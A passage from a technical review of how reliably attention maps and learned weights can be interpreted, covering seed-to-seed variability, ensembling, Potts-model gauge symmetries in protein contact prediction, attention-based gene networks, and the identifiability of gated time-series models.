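With $b = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the typical error (the square root of this expression) is about 0.22 for one copy, 0.11 for 20 copies and 0.102 for 100. It never falls below 0.1. Copies of one configuration may share errors that other configurations don't have, which is probably why mixing configurations worked better on Gaussian AND.

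Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, measured the scatter in a much larger problem. They trained ten networks to predict people's height from more than half a million genetic variants, using data from about 300,000 participants in the UK Biobank. The networks have no attention, so Reynolds and Pan used four gradient-based methods to measure the importance of each variant. For every variant, they divided the standard deviation of its importance across the ten networks by its mean. The median ratio was between 0.38 and 0.46, depending on the method. If the scatter is independent between networks, averaging the importance over all ten should reduce the ratio to about 0.12 to 0.14.

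A stable ranking of variants can still be wrong, so Reynolds and Pan trained another network on data to which they had added 400 artificial variants with known effects. Every method ranked all the variants with simple additive effects in the top 1%. But only 1% to 24% of the recessive variants, which have an effect only if a person inherits two copies, ranked that high, as did about 20% of the variants that act only in pairs. Reynolds and Pan did not test whether combining networks would find more of these variants, which it would do only if different networks missed different ones.

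Ensembling has also had mixed results with other explanations. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) reports that simple ensembling on average doubled the agreement between explanations on key measures. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed found almost no improvement on chest X-rays. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks an explanation came from, and converted its accuracy into a consistency score from 0 (the classifier is always right) to 1 (it can only guess). The score was 0.333 for single networks and 0.337 for ensembles of three, although the ensembles were more accurate (80.8% against 75.7%).

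Three networks is a small ensemble, and the measure is very strict. A score of 0.333 means that the classifier identified the right network about 83% of the time, but it could do that using a small, regular difference in a few pixels. On handwritten digits, Watson and colleagues found a score of 0.22 for an ensemble of ten networks and 0 for a single network of a similar type, so larger ensembles may do somewhat better.

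### Two identical inputs

Shared error is a particular problem when the data do not determine the answer. In the earlier example, a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ from two inputs that are equal in all the training data. If the true weights are (2, 0), so that only the first input matters, any two weights that add up to 2 still predict perfectly.

Because the inputs are identical, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its starting value. A copy that starts from (0.4, −0.2) ends at (1.3, 0.7), and one that starts from (−0.5, 0.3) ends at (0.6, 1.4). If the starting values are random with a mean of zero, the average of the final weights over many copies approaches (1, 1).

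With starting values that have a standard deviation of 0.5, each final weight has a standard deviation of about 0.35. The average over 100 copies has a standard error of 0.035, so a researcher would report the first weight as 1.00 ± 0.04 when the correct value is 2. Using more copies would shrink the standard error without bringing the average closer to 2. The average also depends on how the researcher chose the starting values. If these had means of 1 and 0, the final weights would average 1.5 and 0.5. The data determine only the sum of the weights, which is 2 in every copy.

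In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) use the proof checker Lean to prove a related result about rankings. If retrained models can rank two inputs in opposite orders, no single ranking can match every model and put every pair in order, because a ranking that puts A above B is wrong for the models that put B above A. One can instead keep a separate ranking for each model, or average over models and accept ties.

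Averaging doesn't produce exact ties. As one adds copies, the averages for two interchangeable inputs move closer together, but either is still equally likely to be slightly larger. Caraker and colleagues therefore treat two inputs as tied if the average difference between them is less than 1.96 times its standard error.

If one input really is more important, averaging eventually finds the correct order. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in average importance between two inputs and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference between copies. To have at most a 5% chance of the wrong order, one needs about

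$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

copies. If $\Delta$ is as large as $\sigma$, three copies are enough. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size (perimeter and area) had a correlation of 0.98, and the difference in their importance was only about $0.15\sigma$. The formula then gives 120 copies. Caraker and colleagues found that the order still changed in 45% of comparisons between ensembles of 10 and in 30% between ensembles of 25. It never changed for ensembles of 50, but they had trained only 50 models. Unless they drew some models more than once, all ensembles of that size were identical, so this last result is not evidence of convergence.

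These results are for models based on decision trees. Small neural networks trained on the same data were less stable, with 87% of all pairs of inputs changing order in more than 10% of comparisons, against 37% for the trees. The explanation method uses random samples, so its results can vary even when the network doesn't change. To measure this variation, Caraker and colleagues applied the method 20 times to one fixed network. Only 11% of pairs were unstable, so most of the variation came from retraining.

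A stable average may still be the wrong explanation for an individual decision. In a simulation with five correlated types of income, Caraker and colleagues found that 43.2% of refused loan applicants would get a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging gave everyone a stable reason, but that reason describes what the 25 models typically do. Like the bank's applicant in Chen and colleagues' example, these people need the reason from the model the lender used to refuse them.

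### Matching heads and separating solutions

The classifiers in Haab and colleagues' study have a single attention unit, so it is clear which maps to average. With several heads, one first has to match the heads across copies, because their order is arbitrary. Suppose that in one copy the first head puts all its weight on the previous token and the second head on the token before that, while in another copy the roles are reversed. Averaging the two first heads together and the two second heads together gives two identical maps, each with a weight of 0.5 on both tokens, and the difference between the heads' roles is lost. One can instead compare every head in one copy with every head in the other on the same inputs, which takes 144 comparisons for 12 heads, and then choose the pairing with the greatest total similarity.

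Even after matching, the copies may have found different solutions. In the film review, one copy may rely on "dull" and another on "waste". The average map would give each word half the weight, but neither copy uses both. The problem is worse when the maps contradict each other. If half the copies rank the positive instances first and the other half rank them last, the average can be almost flat, although every copy clearly distinguishes positive from negative instances.

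Averaging weight matrices that are each correct can produce one that is not. In the toy problem $ab = 6$, both (2, 3) and (6, 1) are correct, but their average is (4, 2), whose product is 8. With two identical inputs, the average of several solutions is always another solution, because the possible weights lie on a straight line, but most networks don't have this property. It therefore helps to look at the individual copies before averaging, to see whether they scatter around one solution or form separate groups. If they scatter around one solution, a separate test is still needed to check whether the data can determine the answer.

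### A consensus from 100 brain-imaging models

Mensch, Mairal and colleagues (2018), in *Extracting Universal Representations of Cognition across Brain-Imaging Studies*, trained a model on 40,000 maps of brain activity from 35 studies to predict what a person was doing in the scanner, such as listening to music or looking at faces. They combined 100 copies of the model without averaging matrices whose entries had no fixed meaning.

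The model has three linear layers and no attention. The first, which stays fixed during this training, summarises each map by the activity of 465 brain networks. The second layer, $L$, combines these into 128 numbers, and the third has a separate matrix $U_j$ for each study $j$ that turns the 128 numbers into a prediction. Replacing $L$ by $ML$ and every $U_j$ by $U_jM^{-1}$, for any invertible $M$, leaves all predictions unchanged, a symmetry like that of the query and key matrices. The dropout that Mensch and colleagues used in training should in theory break this symmetry, but the individual rows of $L$ still had no clear meaning.

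The symmetry cannot change the span of $L$, the set of all linear combinations of its rows. For example, the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have the same span as (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), since both pairs span all vectors whose last entry is zero. A plain average of $L$ across copies can destroy the span. If one copy has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and another has the same rows with opposite signs, the average is zero.

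Mensch and colleagues trained the model from 100 seeds, stacked the 100 versions of $L$ into one matrix, and found the 128 directions that captured the most variance. These captured 98% of it when the copies differed only in the order of the data, and 96% when they also had different initial weights. If the spans had been unrelated, 128 of 465 directions would have captured around a third. The copies had therefore learned nearly the same span, at least in the directions where the weights were large. Directions with small weights contribute little to the variance, so they could still differ considerably.

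To get readable rows, Mensch and colleagues looked for one matrix of 128 rows whose combinations reproduce all 100 versions of $L$ as closely as possible. They required its entries to be non-negative and mostly zero, which removes most of the freedom to mix the rows. They also averaged the products $U_jL$, which the symmetry doesn't affect, and fitted new third-layer matrices to match them. Many of the resulting brain networks made sense. For example, one contained areas that the model used to recognise calculation tasks, and others covered the parts of the motor cortex that control the hands. Imposing the same requirements during training had greatly reduced accuracy.

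These rows are also not unique. Mensch and colleagues started both the training and the search for a consensus from brain networks they had found in people at rest. Without this starting point, most of the rows were still meaningful, but more of them combined scattered regions with no obvious connection. The span is consistent across the 100 copies, but how it divides into 128 brain networks depends partly on the starting point and on the requirement that the entries be non-negative and sparse.

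## Protein contacts and gene networks

Biologists use attention maps to find out which parts of a protein touch each other and which genes affect each other's activity. They can check the protein contacts against three-dimensional structures known from experiments. The gene interactions are much harder to check because databases of gene regulation contain only a fraction of the real ones.

### Correlated mutations

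A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. The chain folds, so two positions far apart along it can end up side by side. If they have to fit together, a mutation at one is often harmful unless a matching mutation occurs at the other. The amino acids at these two positions therefore vary together across thousands of related proteins.

Positions can also vary together without touching. *From Principal Component to Direct Coupling Analysis of Coevolution in Proteins* explains that if position 1 interacts with position 2, and 2 with 3, then 1 and 3 will be correlated. In a simple chain where both direct correlations are 0.8, the indirect one is 0.64.

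Direct coupling analysis separates the two kinds of correlation with a Potts model, which comes from the physics of magnets. Researchers first align the related sequences so that matching positions share a column, and count a gap as a 21st letter. The model gives a sequence $a = (a_1,\dots,a_L)$ the probability

$$P(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i(a_i) + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\Big).$$

The field $h_i(a)$ is large if amino acid $a$ is common at position $i$ regardless of the rest of the sequence. The coupling $J_{ij}(a,b)$ is positive if $a$ at position $i$ and $b$ at position $j$ occur together more often than the fields alone predict. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the chain of three positions, the two direct couplings account for the correlation of 0.64, so the coupling between 1 and 3 can be zero. Strong couplings are a good sign that two positions are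 in contact, according to *Toward Inferring Potts Models for Phylogenetically Correlated Sequence Data*.

A common way to fit the model is the pseudo-likelihood method, which adjusts $h$ and $J$ to predict each amino acid from all the others in its sequence.

### Moving terms between fields and couplings

The sequences do not determine $h$ and $J$ completely. Suppose a protein has two positions and only two amino acids, A and B. All fields are zero, and the coupling table, with a row for each amino acid at position 1, is

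$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now add 3 to the top row and set $h_1(\mathrm{A})$ to −3. The table becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

but every sequence has the same total as before. For AA it is 4 − 3 = 1, and for AB it is 2 − 3 = −1. In general, one can add any function $K(a)$ to $J_{ij}(a,b)$ and subtract it from $h_i(a)$ without changing any probability.

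This symmetry matters because researchers summarise each coupling table by a single number, usually its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The norm is 2 for the first table and about 4.7 for the second, although both describe the same protein. A table with the rows (3, 3) and (0, 0) has a norm of about 4.2 but describes no interaction, because its entries depend only on the amino acid at position 1.

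The usual solution is a convention called the zero-sum gauge. It replaces each table by

$$J'_{ij}(a,b) = J_{ij}(a,b) - J_{ij}(a,\cdot) - J_{ij}(\cdot,b) + J_{ij}(\cdot,\cdot),$$

where a dot stands for the average over that amino acid, and moves what it has removed into the fields. Every row and column of the new table adds up to zero. Both versions of the example turn into the first table, and the table with rows (3, 3) and (0, 0) turns into zeros. Among all equivalent tables, this one has the smallest norm, so the couplings keep only what the fields cannot express.

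The convention is arbitrary, but some combinations of couplings are the same under every convention. In the example, $J(\mathrm{A},\mathrm{A}) - J(\mathrm{A},\mathrm{B}) - J(\mathrm{B},\mathrm{A}) + J(\mathrm{B},\mathrm{B})$ is 4 in both versions. Sequence data can determine these combinations, and the zero-sum table contains exactly this information.

Some positions have high scores with almost every other position, so one more correction usually follows. If $F_{ij}$ is the norm for a pair, the average product correction subtracts $F_{i\cdot}F_{\cdot j}/F_{\cdot\cdot}$, the product of the two positions' average scores divided by the overall average.

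### Factored attention

A Potts model for a protein with 100 positions has 4,950 pairs and 441 couplings for each, or about 2.2 million in total. Factored attention replaces them by a sum over heads:

$$J_{ij}(a,b) = \sum_h A^h_{ij}\,V^h(a,b), \qquad A^h = \mathrm{softmax}(Q^h K^{h\top}).$$

Each head has an attention map $A^h$ between positions, shared by every sequence in the protein family, and a table $V^h$ of how amino acids interact. With 32 heads and queries of 20 numbers, the model would need only about 142,000 parameters.

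Bhattacharya and colleagues introduced this model in 2020. *Direct coupling analysis and the attention mechanism* (Caredda and Pagnani, 2025) reports that it predicted contacts almost as well as the usual Potts models. The amino-acid tables from one protein family also worked for others, which makes sense if amino-acid chemistry is much the same everywhere. In the same study, one layer of factored attention performed as well as a deep transformer and clearly better than one layer of standard attention.

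*Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2023) explains why. It considers a Potts model in which the coupling between two positions is a number specific to that pair, multiplied by an amino-acid table that all pairs share. In this model, the formula for predicting a hidden amino acid has exactly the form of a factored attention layer with one head. Training the layer to fill in hidden amino acids is then the same as fitting the Potts model by pseudo-likelihood, a method whose estimates approach the true values as the number of sequences grows.

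The test used 3,000 artificial sequences of 20 positions, with an interaction matrix of zeros and ones. A standard one-layer transformer recovered the matrix only roughly and did not reach the lowest possible prediction error. A three-layer transformer predicted better but had no single map to read. The factored layer reached the lowest possible error and recovered the matrix perfectly.

The result depends on a close match between the model and the data. Attention weights cannot be negative, and neither could the entries of this interaction matrix. If some pairs of positions had the opposite preference from others, one head would not be enough. Even in the ideal case, halving all the weights between different positions and doubling the amino-acid table gives the same predictions, since each position's weight on itself can increase to make up the difference. The data therefore determine the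 interactions only up to a common factor, which doesn't affect their ranking. Rende and colleagues also repeated some of their training 30 times, but to measure the average prediction error, not the agreement between maps.

### Different starting points

An ordinary Potts model fitted by pseudo-likelihood, with a small penalty on large parameters, has a single best solution, so the random seed hardly matters. Factored attention lacks this guarantee because it multiplies learned matrices and applies a softmax. Caredda and Pagnani found that training it from different random starting points gave slightly different solutions for real protein families. A core of contacts, proportional in size to the protein's length, appeared consistently, while the remaining predictions varied.

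They recommend about 20 runs and give each pair of positions its highest score across them. This keeps contacts that only some runs find, but unlike averaging, it also favours scores that are high by chance. If the score of a pair that does not touch varies randomly between runs, the highest of 20 scores will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the pair's mean.

Caredda and Pagnani also tried a simpler score, which adds up the attention maps of all heads and ignores the amino-acid tables. Unlike the couplings, this sum can differ between models that make identical predictions. Suppose that for position 1, one head attends to position 5 with table $V_1$ and another attends to position 9 with table $V_2$. The sum of the maps is 1 for both pairs. But the first head could also use the table $V_1 - V_2$, while the second divides its attention equally between positions 5 and 9 and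 uses $2V_2$. The couplings are still $V_1$ and $V_2$, but the summed attention is now 1.5 for position 5 and 0.5 for position 9. (This is the same freedom that allowed blurred heads in the small transformers of Yüksel and colleagues.)

In practice, the two scores predicted contacts about equally well, and which was better depended on the protein family. This freedom apparently doesn't alter the trained maps enough to make them poor predictors of contacts. Still, the couplings are safer to compare between copies, once they are in the same gauge.

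### Contacts in protein language models

Protein language models learn from millions of varied sequences and don't need an alignment. Most are standard transformers that predict hidden amino acids, so their attention maps change with the input sequence. In five early models, *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) found heads that placed between 44.5% and 63.2% of their attention on amino acid pairs in contact, although only 1.3% of all pairs touch.

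Such heads are rare. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that 6 of the 480 heads in one of these models, ProtBert-BFD, carried most of the information about contacts. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) describes a simple way to use them. The method ranks all heads by how well they predict the contacts of just ten proteins with known structures, then averages the maps of the best heads for any new protein. The maps first go through the average product correction.

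Thorstenson compared this average with the Categorical Jacobian, a method that replaces each amino acid with each of the 19 alternatives in turn and records how the predictions at other positions change. For a protein of 200 amino acids, this takes about 3,800 runs of the model. The method's advantage is that it depends only on the model's input-output function, so two copies with the same function would give the same result even if their attention heads differed.

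Many test proteins resemble sequences in the models' training data. For the main comparison, Thorstenson therefore used 29 proteins whose structures appeared after the training data of the models below, and removed any with close relatives in a large sequence database. Two positions are in contact if they are within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres), and the comparison includes only pairs at least 24 positions apart along the chain. The table shows the share of each method's top predictions that were real contacts, with one prediction for every two amino acids in the protein.

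| Model | Best single head | Average of ten heads | Categorical Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.396 | 0.459 | 0.369 |
| ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | 0.347 | 0.463 | 0.369 |
| ProtT5-XL | 0.354 | 0.418 | 0.359 |
| ESM-1b | 0.340 | 0.348 | 0.289 |

ProtT5-XL needs a variant of the Jacobian that measures changes in its internal vectors. The average of ten heads was better than the Jacobian in every model, though all four rows use the same 29 proteins. On an older benchmark, the Jacobian scored 0.733 with the smaller ESM-2, about twice its score here. Some of that difference probably comes from overlap with the training data, and some from harder proteins.

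The number of useful heads varies between models. In the smallest version of ESM-2, one head was best for more than 65% of the proteins, and adding many others made the prediction worse. In the 650-million-parameter version, different heads were best for different proteins, so averaging them helped. The method failed on ProGen2, a GPT-style model that predicts each amino acid only from earlier ones. On the older benchmark, the best head in the larger version of ProGen2 scored 0.193, compared with 0.678 for ESM-2. Thorstenson suspects that reading in both directions is important, but the models also differ in other ways.

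These comparisons are between different models, with one trained copy of each, so they don't measure seed variability. With a different seed, the contact information might well be in other heads, but that would be a minor problem because ten known structures are enough to find the heads again. Testing on the same ten proteins would also show whether a copy had no good heads.

Measured structures are therefore a large part of why interpretation works well in this case. Factored attention also helps because it has nearly the same form as the Potts model, the statistical model of the data, and because researchers know its main symmetry and remove it before they score the couplings. Standard protein language models don't match a Potts model so closely, and their users depend even more on known structures to pick out the right heads.

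### From cells to a gene network

Single-cell sequencing measures how much RNA each gene has produced in each of many cells. A transformer can treat each gene as a token, with a vector that depends on the gene and its measured amount of RNA. For a cell with 2,000 active genes, every attention head produces a 2,000-by-2,000 map. Researchers have to combine the maps of thousands of cells to get a single gene network.

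Wu, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ADInteractome*, trained such a transformer to distinguish brain cells of 42 donors with severe Alzheimer's changes from those of nine donors without the disease. They score each pair of genes by

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{LH\,|X_{ij}|}\sum_{x\in X_{ij}}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{softmax}\big(Z^{l,h}(x)/T\big)_{ij},$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the set of cells in which both genes appear, $L$ and $H$ are the numbers of layers and heads per layer, and $Z$ contains the scores before the softmax. Setting $T = 3$ makes the weights more even. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 normally give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but with $T = 3$ they give 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

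Dividing by the number of cells prevents pairs from ranking high merely because they often appear together, but it doesn't correct for the number of active genes in a cell. The average weight is 0.001 in a cell with 1,000 active genes and 0.0002 in one with 5,000, so pairs that occur mainly in cells with few active genes tend to rank higher.

Wu and colleagues warn against treating a single raw attention weight as direct evidence of a molecular interaction. They list several things that can affect the weight, including competition between tokens, how commonly a gene is active, and the training objective. They use the ranking to suggest hypotheses, then check whether known interactions of Alzheimer's genes rank high.

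They assume that a network that classifies cells accurately must contain informative patterns of gene interaction. The classifiers of Haab and colleagues are a counterexample, since many had nearly perfect accuracy but poor maps. The task may not need attention either. On 18 types of brain cell, the transformer had F1 scores of 0.93 to 1.00, and a simpler network without attention scored 0.94 to 0.99. Each cell also takes its label from its donor, so if cells from the same person were in both the training and test data, a network could do well by recognising the donors.

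### Why attention can resemble co-expression

Genes are co-expressed if their activity rises and falls together across cells. This can happen because one gene controls the other or because a third gene controls both. Indirect correlations in proteins pose the same problem.

An early gene transformer shows how attention can end up close to co-expression. In *Transformer for Gene Expression Modeling (T-GEM)*, Zhang, Hasib and colleagues (2022) represent each gene by a single number, its activity $x_g$. In the first layer, the score between genes $g$ and $i$ is the product of a query $w_g x_g$ and a key $u_i x_i$, where $w_g$ and $u_i$ are learned numbers. The average score over many cells is therefore

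$$w_g\,u_i \times \text{average of } x_g x_i.$$

The last factor is large if the two genes are often active together, or simply if both are very active.

Within one cell, these scores contain even less information about pairs. If three genes have the keys 3, 1 and −2, a gene with the query 0.5 gives them scores of 1.5, 0.5 and −1, and a gene with the query 2 gives them 6, 2 and −4. All positive queries rank the genes in the same order, and all negative queries reverse it. The average product correction from the protein work would reduce a matrix of such scores to zero, because each score is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Zhang and colleagues built their gene network from the last layer and weighted the attention by its effect on the classification, so this argument does not apply directly to their final result. Larger models represent each gene with a long vector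 and can learn more complicated scores.

### Does attention add anything?

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested two of these larger models, Geneformer and scGPT. The main test used experiments on leukaemia cells in which researchers had reduced the activity of one gene at a time. If Geneformer's attention reflects regulation, genes whose activity then changed should have larger attention scores with the reduced gene than genes whose activity did not.

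Across 280 such experiments, attention had an AUC of 0.704 and correlation between the genes' activities had an AUC of 0.703. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies between cells did better, with an AUC of 0.881. This ranking is the same in every experiment, so it contains no information about which gene controls which. It probably scores well because highly variable genes respond to many kinds of disturbance.

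Kendiukhov then combined variance with two other properties of single genes, their average activity and how often they were undetected. The three together gave an AUC of 0.895. Adding attention lowered this by 0.0004, and adding correlation lowered it by 0.002.

Attention did better than correlation in retinal cells, with an AUC of 0.747 against 0.658, but variance alone reached 0.866. In experiments that increased the activity of genes in leukaemia cells, attention did worse than correlation (0.55 against 0.65). So whether attention does better than correlation depends on the cells and the experiment. Single-gene properties predicted the changes better than either in both cell types where Kendiukhov compared them.

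These single-gene properties are a little like the fields in a Potts model. Protein researchers remove what each position explains on its own before they score a pair. Kendiukhov did something similar for genes, using a database of known regulatory links. Removing what the genes' expression levels could predict reduced the AUC of attention from 0.66 to 0.54, but reduced the AUC of correlation only from 0.63 to 0.62. About three quarters of the signal in attention was not specific to the pair.

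Kendiukhov reports rank correlations of only 0.31 to 0.42 between attention and co-expression, which leaves most of the variation in attention unexplained, so we can't conclude that attention reflects only co-expression. The reference data are also imperfect. Reducing one gene's activity affects others indirectly, and databases of regulation are incomplete and may describe other tissues. On brain cells, attention had an AUC of 0.524 against such a database, and two methods designed to find gene networks scored about the same (0.523 and 0.526). All three scores are close to chance, so it is hard to tell whether the attention map or the database is poor.

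### Attention and importance in an ADHD study

Ali (2026), in *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, compared a graph attention network's attention with what the network actually uses. The data came from blood samples from 39 people with ADHD and 37 without, and each sample measured many cells together rather than single cells. In a graph attention network, genes attend only to genes that the researcher has already linked to them. Here the links were based on co-expression or known protein interactions.

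Ali measured each gene's importance by shuffling its values between people and recording how much the network's AUC fell. Attention had a rank correlation of −0.35 with this measure across 475 genes, and −0.57 across the top 100. Its correlation with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, was −0.22 overall and −0.41 for the top 100. None of the 20 genes with the most attention were in the top 20 for either of the other methods.

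A negative correlation is odd, because useless attention weights should give a correlation near zero. Ali suggests that attention may have followed the total amount of RNA or the structure of the graph, and the second explanation seems plausible. The average attention weight is about 0.5 for a gene with two neighbours and about 0.02 for a gene with 50, so averaging over a gene's links produces higher scores for genes with few links. If well-connected genes have more influence on the prediction, the correlation would be negative even if the network had learned nothing about ADHD.

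The network may have learned very little. Its average AUC was 0.644 with the real diagnoses and 0.613 after Ali shuffled them between people, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.327). This is good evidence that a large attention weight doesn't necessarily mean a gene is important, but weaker evidence about networks that predict well.

### Seeds in the gene studies

Almost all the gene results above come from single trained models. Kendiukhov's Geneformer results use one published model. Zhang and colleagues kept the model with the best validation performance. To test against chance, Ali trained ten networks on the real diagnoses, but took the attention weights from one saved network for each of five divisions of the data. *ADInteractome* averages its score over cells, layers and heads, but not over retrained copies of the model.

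Kendiukhov compares seeds for scGPT on kidney cells, but these seeds determined which cells went into the calculation. For each gene, the comparison kept the 100 other genes with the highest attention scores. Networks from different seeds shared about 70% of their links with 200 cells but only about 45% with 1,000 cells, although larger samples normally make an average more stable. Two random lists of 100 from the roughly 1,900 genes would share about 5%.

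Kendiukhov attributes the decline to the greater variety of cell types in larger samples. If a link has a strength of 0.5 in a cell type that makes up a tenth of the sample, and is absent elsewhere, its average strength is only 0.05. Kendiukhov proposes grouping similar cells, computing the scores within each group, and combining them. In simulations, this improved the recovery of known links by up to 1.85 times. On Geneformer's attention maps for 497 brain cells, it raised a layer's AUC by at most 0.06.

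## Interaction terms in time-series models

The gene studies looked for interactions without first establishing whether the measurements could determine them. Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, answer that question for one family of time-series models. They prove when the data determine which variables change the effects of others, and they propose one check to run before training and another to run after it.

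### Effects multiplied by gates

Nitrogen dioxide may raise ozone levels more on warm days than on cold ones. In that case, nitrogen dioxide is the source, ozone is the target, and temperature is a modulator, because it changes how strongly the source affects the target.

*Neural Additive Vector Autoregression Models for Causal Discovery in Time Series* (2020) introduced a model that predicts each variable by adding up learned functions, one for the recent past of each source. Such a sum can't represent modulation, since nitrogen dioxide contributes the same amount whatever the temperature. Kuskova and colleagues therefore multiply each function by gates:

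$$\hat x_{i,t} = \beta_i + \sum_j f_{ij}(x_j)\prod_{k\in M_{ij}} g_{ijk}(x_k).$$

Here $x_j$ is the last $K$ values of variable $j$, and $\beta_i$ is a constant. The base function $f_{ij}$ gives the unmodulated effect of source $j$ on target $i$, and $M_{ij}$ is the set of its modulators. Each gate $g_{ijk}$ is a positive number that depends on one modulator. If the base function for nitrogen dioxide gives 3, and the temperature gate is 2 on a hot day and 0.5 on a cold day, nitrogen dioxide contributes 6 on the hot day and 1.5 on the cold day.

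Researchers read this model's learned values the way they read attention weights, as evidence of what affects what, although it is not an attention model. It has no queries or keys, and its gates don't have to add up to one. Kuskova and colleagues score each gate $g$ by the average of $(g-1)^2$ and rank the modulators by this score. A gate that is always 1 has no effect and scores 0, while one that is 0.5 half of the time and 1.5 the other half scores 0.25.

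The scores would mean little without a further convention, because a contribution of 6 can be 3 × 2 or 12 × 0.5, as in the toy problem $ab = 6$. Multiplying the base function by $c$ and the gates by $c_k$ leaves every prediction unchanged, as long as these constants multiply to 1. Kuskova and colleagues remove this symmetry by requiring every gate to average 1 over the data. If a gate averages 2, one halves it and doubles the base function. They also drop gates that are always 1, since a model could contain any number of them.

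### What the theorem requires

Suppose two versions of the model follow these conventions and predict the same values wherever data occur. The theorem gives conditions under which they must have the same modulators, base functions and gates.

One condition is that the contributions of different sources are separable, so that no part of one source's contribution could equally well belong to another's. This fails easily if two sources share a modulator. For example, if temperature modulates the effects of both nitrogen dioxide and carbon monoxide, adding any function of temperature to the first contribution and subtracting it from the second leaves the total unchanged, even if the variables are independent. Kuskova and colleagues guarantee separability if the variables are independent and none appears in more than one contribution.

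They also prove a version that allows shared modulators. It counts only the part of a contribution that depends jointly on the source and the modulator, so a function of temperature alone no longer matters. But it doesn't allow a source to modulate another source's effect, and it needs further technical assumptions. Neither version applies to a group of stock markets if every market can be both a source and a modulator, which would be the natural way to model them.

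The other main condition is full-dimensional support. Whenever two values of different variables each occur in the data, they must also occur together, at least approximately. (The functions must also be continuous, and a base function must not be zero over a whole region, where its gates would have no effect.)

A short argument shows why the combinations matter. Suppose two pairs of gates always have the same product:

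$$g_1(x)\,g_2(y) = h_1(x)\,h_2(y), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{g_1(x)}{h_1(x)} = \frac{h_2(y)}{g_2(y)}.$$

The left side of the second equation depends only on $x$ and the right side only on $y$. If $x$ can change while $y$ stays the same, both sides must be constant. Since all the gates average 1, the constant is 1 and the two pairs are identical. This argument fails if $x$ and $y$ always change together.

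### Two modulators that always move together

Let $x$ and $y$ be two modulators with gates proportional to $e^{ax}$ and $e^{by}$. Their product is proportional to $e^{ax+by}$. If $y = x$ in all the data, this is $e^{(a+b)x}$, so only $a+b$ affects the predictions. The pairs $(a, b)$ = (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) therefore fit equally well. The table shows the factor by which each pair multiplies the source's effect, omitting constants that the base function can absorb.

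| Exponents for $x$ and $y$ | Factor when $x = 1$, $y = 1$ | Factor when $x = 1$, $y = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| (0, 1) | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.72 | 1.65 |
| (3, −2) | 2.72 | 20.09 |

In the first choice, $x$ is the only modulator, and in the second, $y$ is. In the last, $y$ weakens an effect that it strengthens in the second. Only an observation in which $x$ and $y$ differ could decide between the choices, so more data with $y = x$ would not help. Averaging over seeds would only give a compromise that depends on the starting points, as with the two identical inputs.

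Requiring the gates to average 1 doesn't remove the uncertainty. If $x$ has a standard normal distribution, this convention only makes the base function 22% smaller for exponents of (0.5, 0.5) than for (1, 0), so the strength of the source's own effect is also uncertain.

It can even be uncertain whether an interaction exists. *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity* (Safaai and Sabatini, 2026) describes a case with three recorded neurons, where the third is active exactly when the first two are both active. A response to the combination of the first two then looks exactly like a response to the third alone.

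Real variables are rarely exact copies of each other, but near-substitutes cause similar problems. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) generated data in which one input directly affected the outcome, while a second largely determined the first but had no direct effect on the outcome. Replacing the direct cause with the indirect one raised the prediction error only from 0.528 to 0.539, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 over five seeds.

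Kuskova and colleagues argue that the same obstacle applies to attention maps because it comes from the data, not the gates. That seems right for maps that people read as discoveries about the world. The positive half of the theorem doesn't apply to attention maps, since its proof relies on the product of separate gates.

### Effective rank

To find out before training whether the candidate variables vary independently enough, Kuskova and colleagues compute the effective rank

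$$r = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} S)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(S^2)},$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the candidates' recent values and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For two variables with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and one past value of each,

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r = \frac{2^2}{2 + 2\rho^2} = \frac{2}{1+\rho^2}.$$

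The effective rank roughly counts the directions in which the data vary. According to *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025), it equals the ordinary rank if the data vary equally in some directions and not at all in the others, and otherwise it is lower. It falls from 2 at a correlation of 0 to 1.6 at 0.5, 1.10 at 0.9 and 1.01 at 0.99.

In their account, a high effective rank is necessary for reliable recovery but not sufficient, because covariance measures only linear relationships. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken et al., 2023) uses a random number $Z$ and its absolute value $|Z|$ as two inputs. Their correlation is 0, so after scaling both to variance 1 their effective rank is 2, the maximum, even though the first input completely determines the second. A gate that depends on $|Z|$ could produce exactly the same values from either input.

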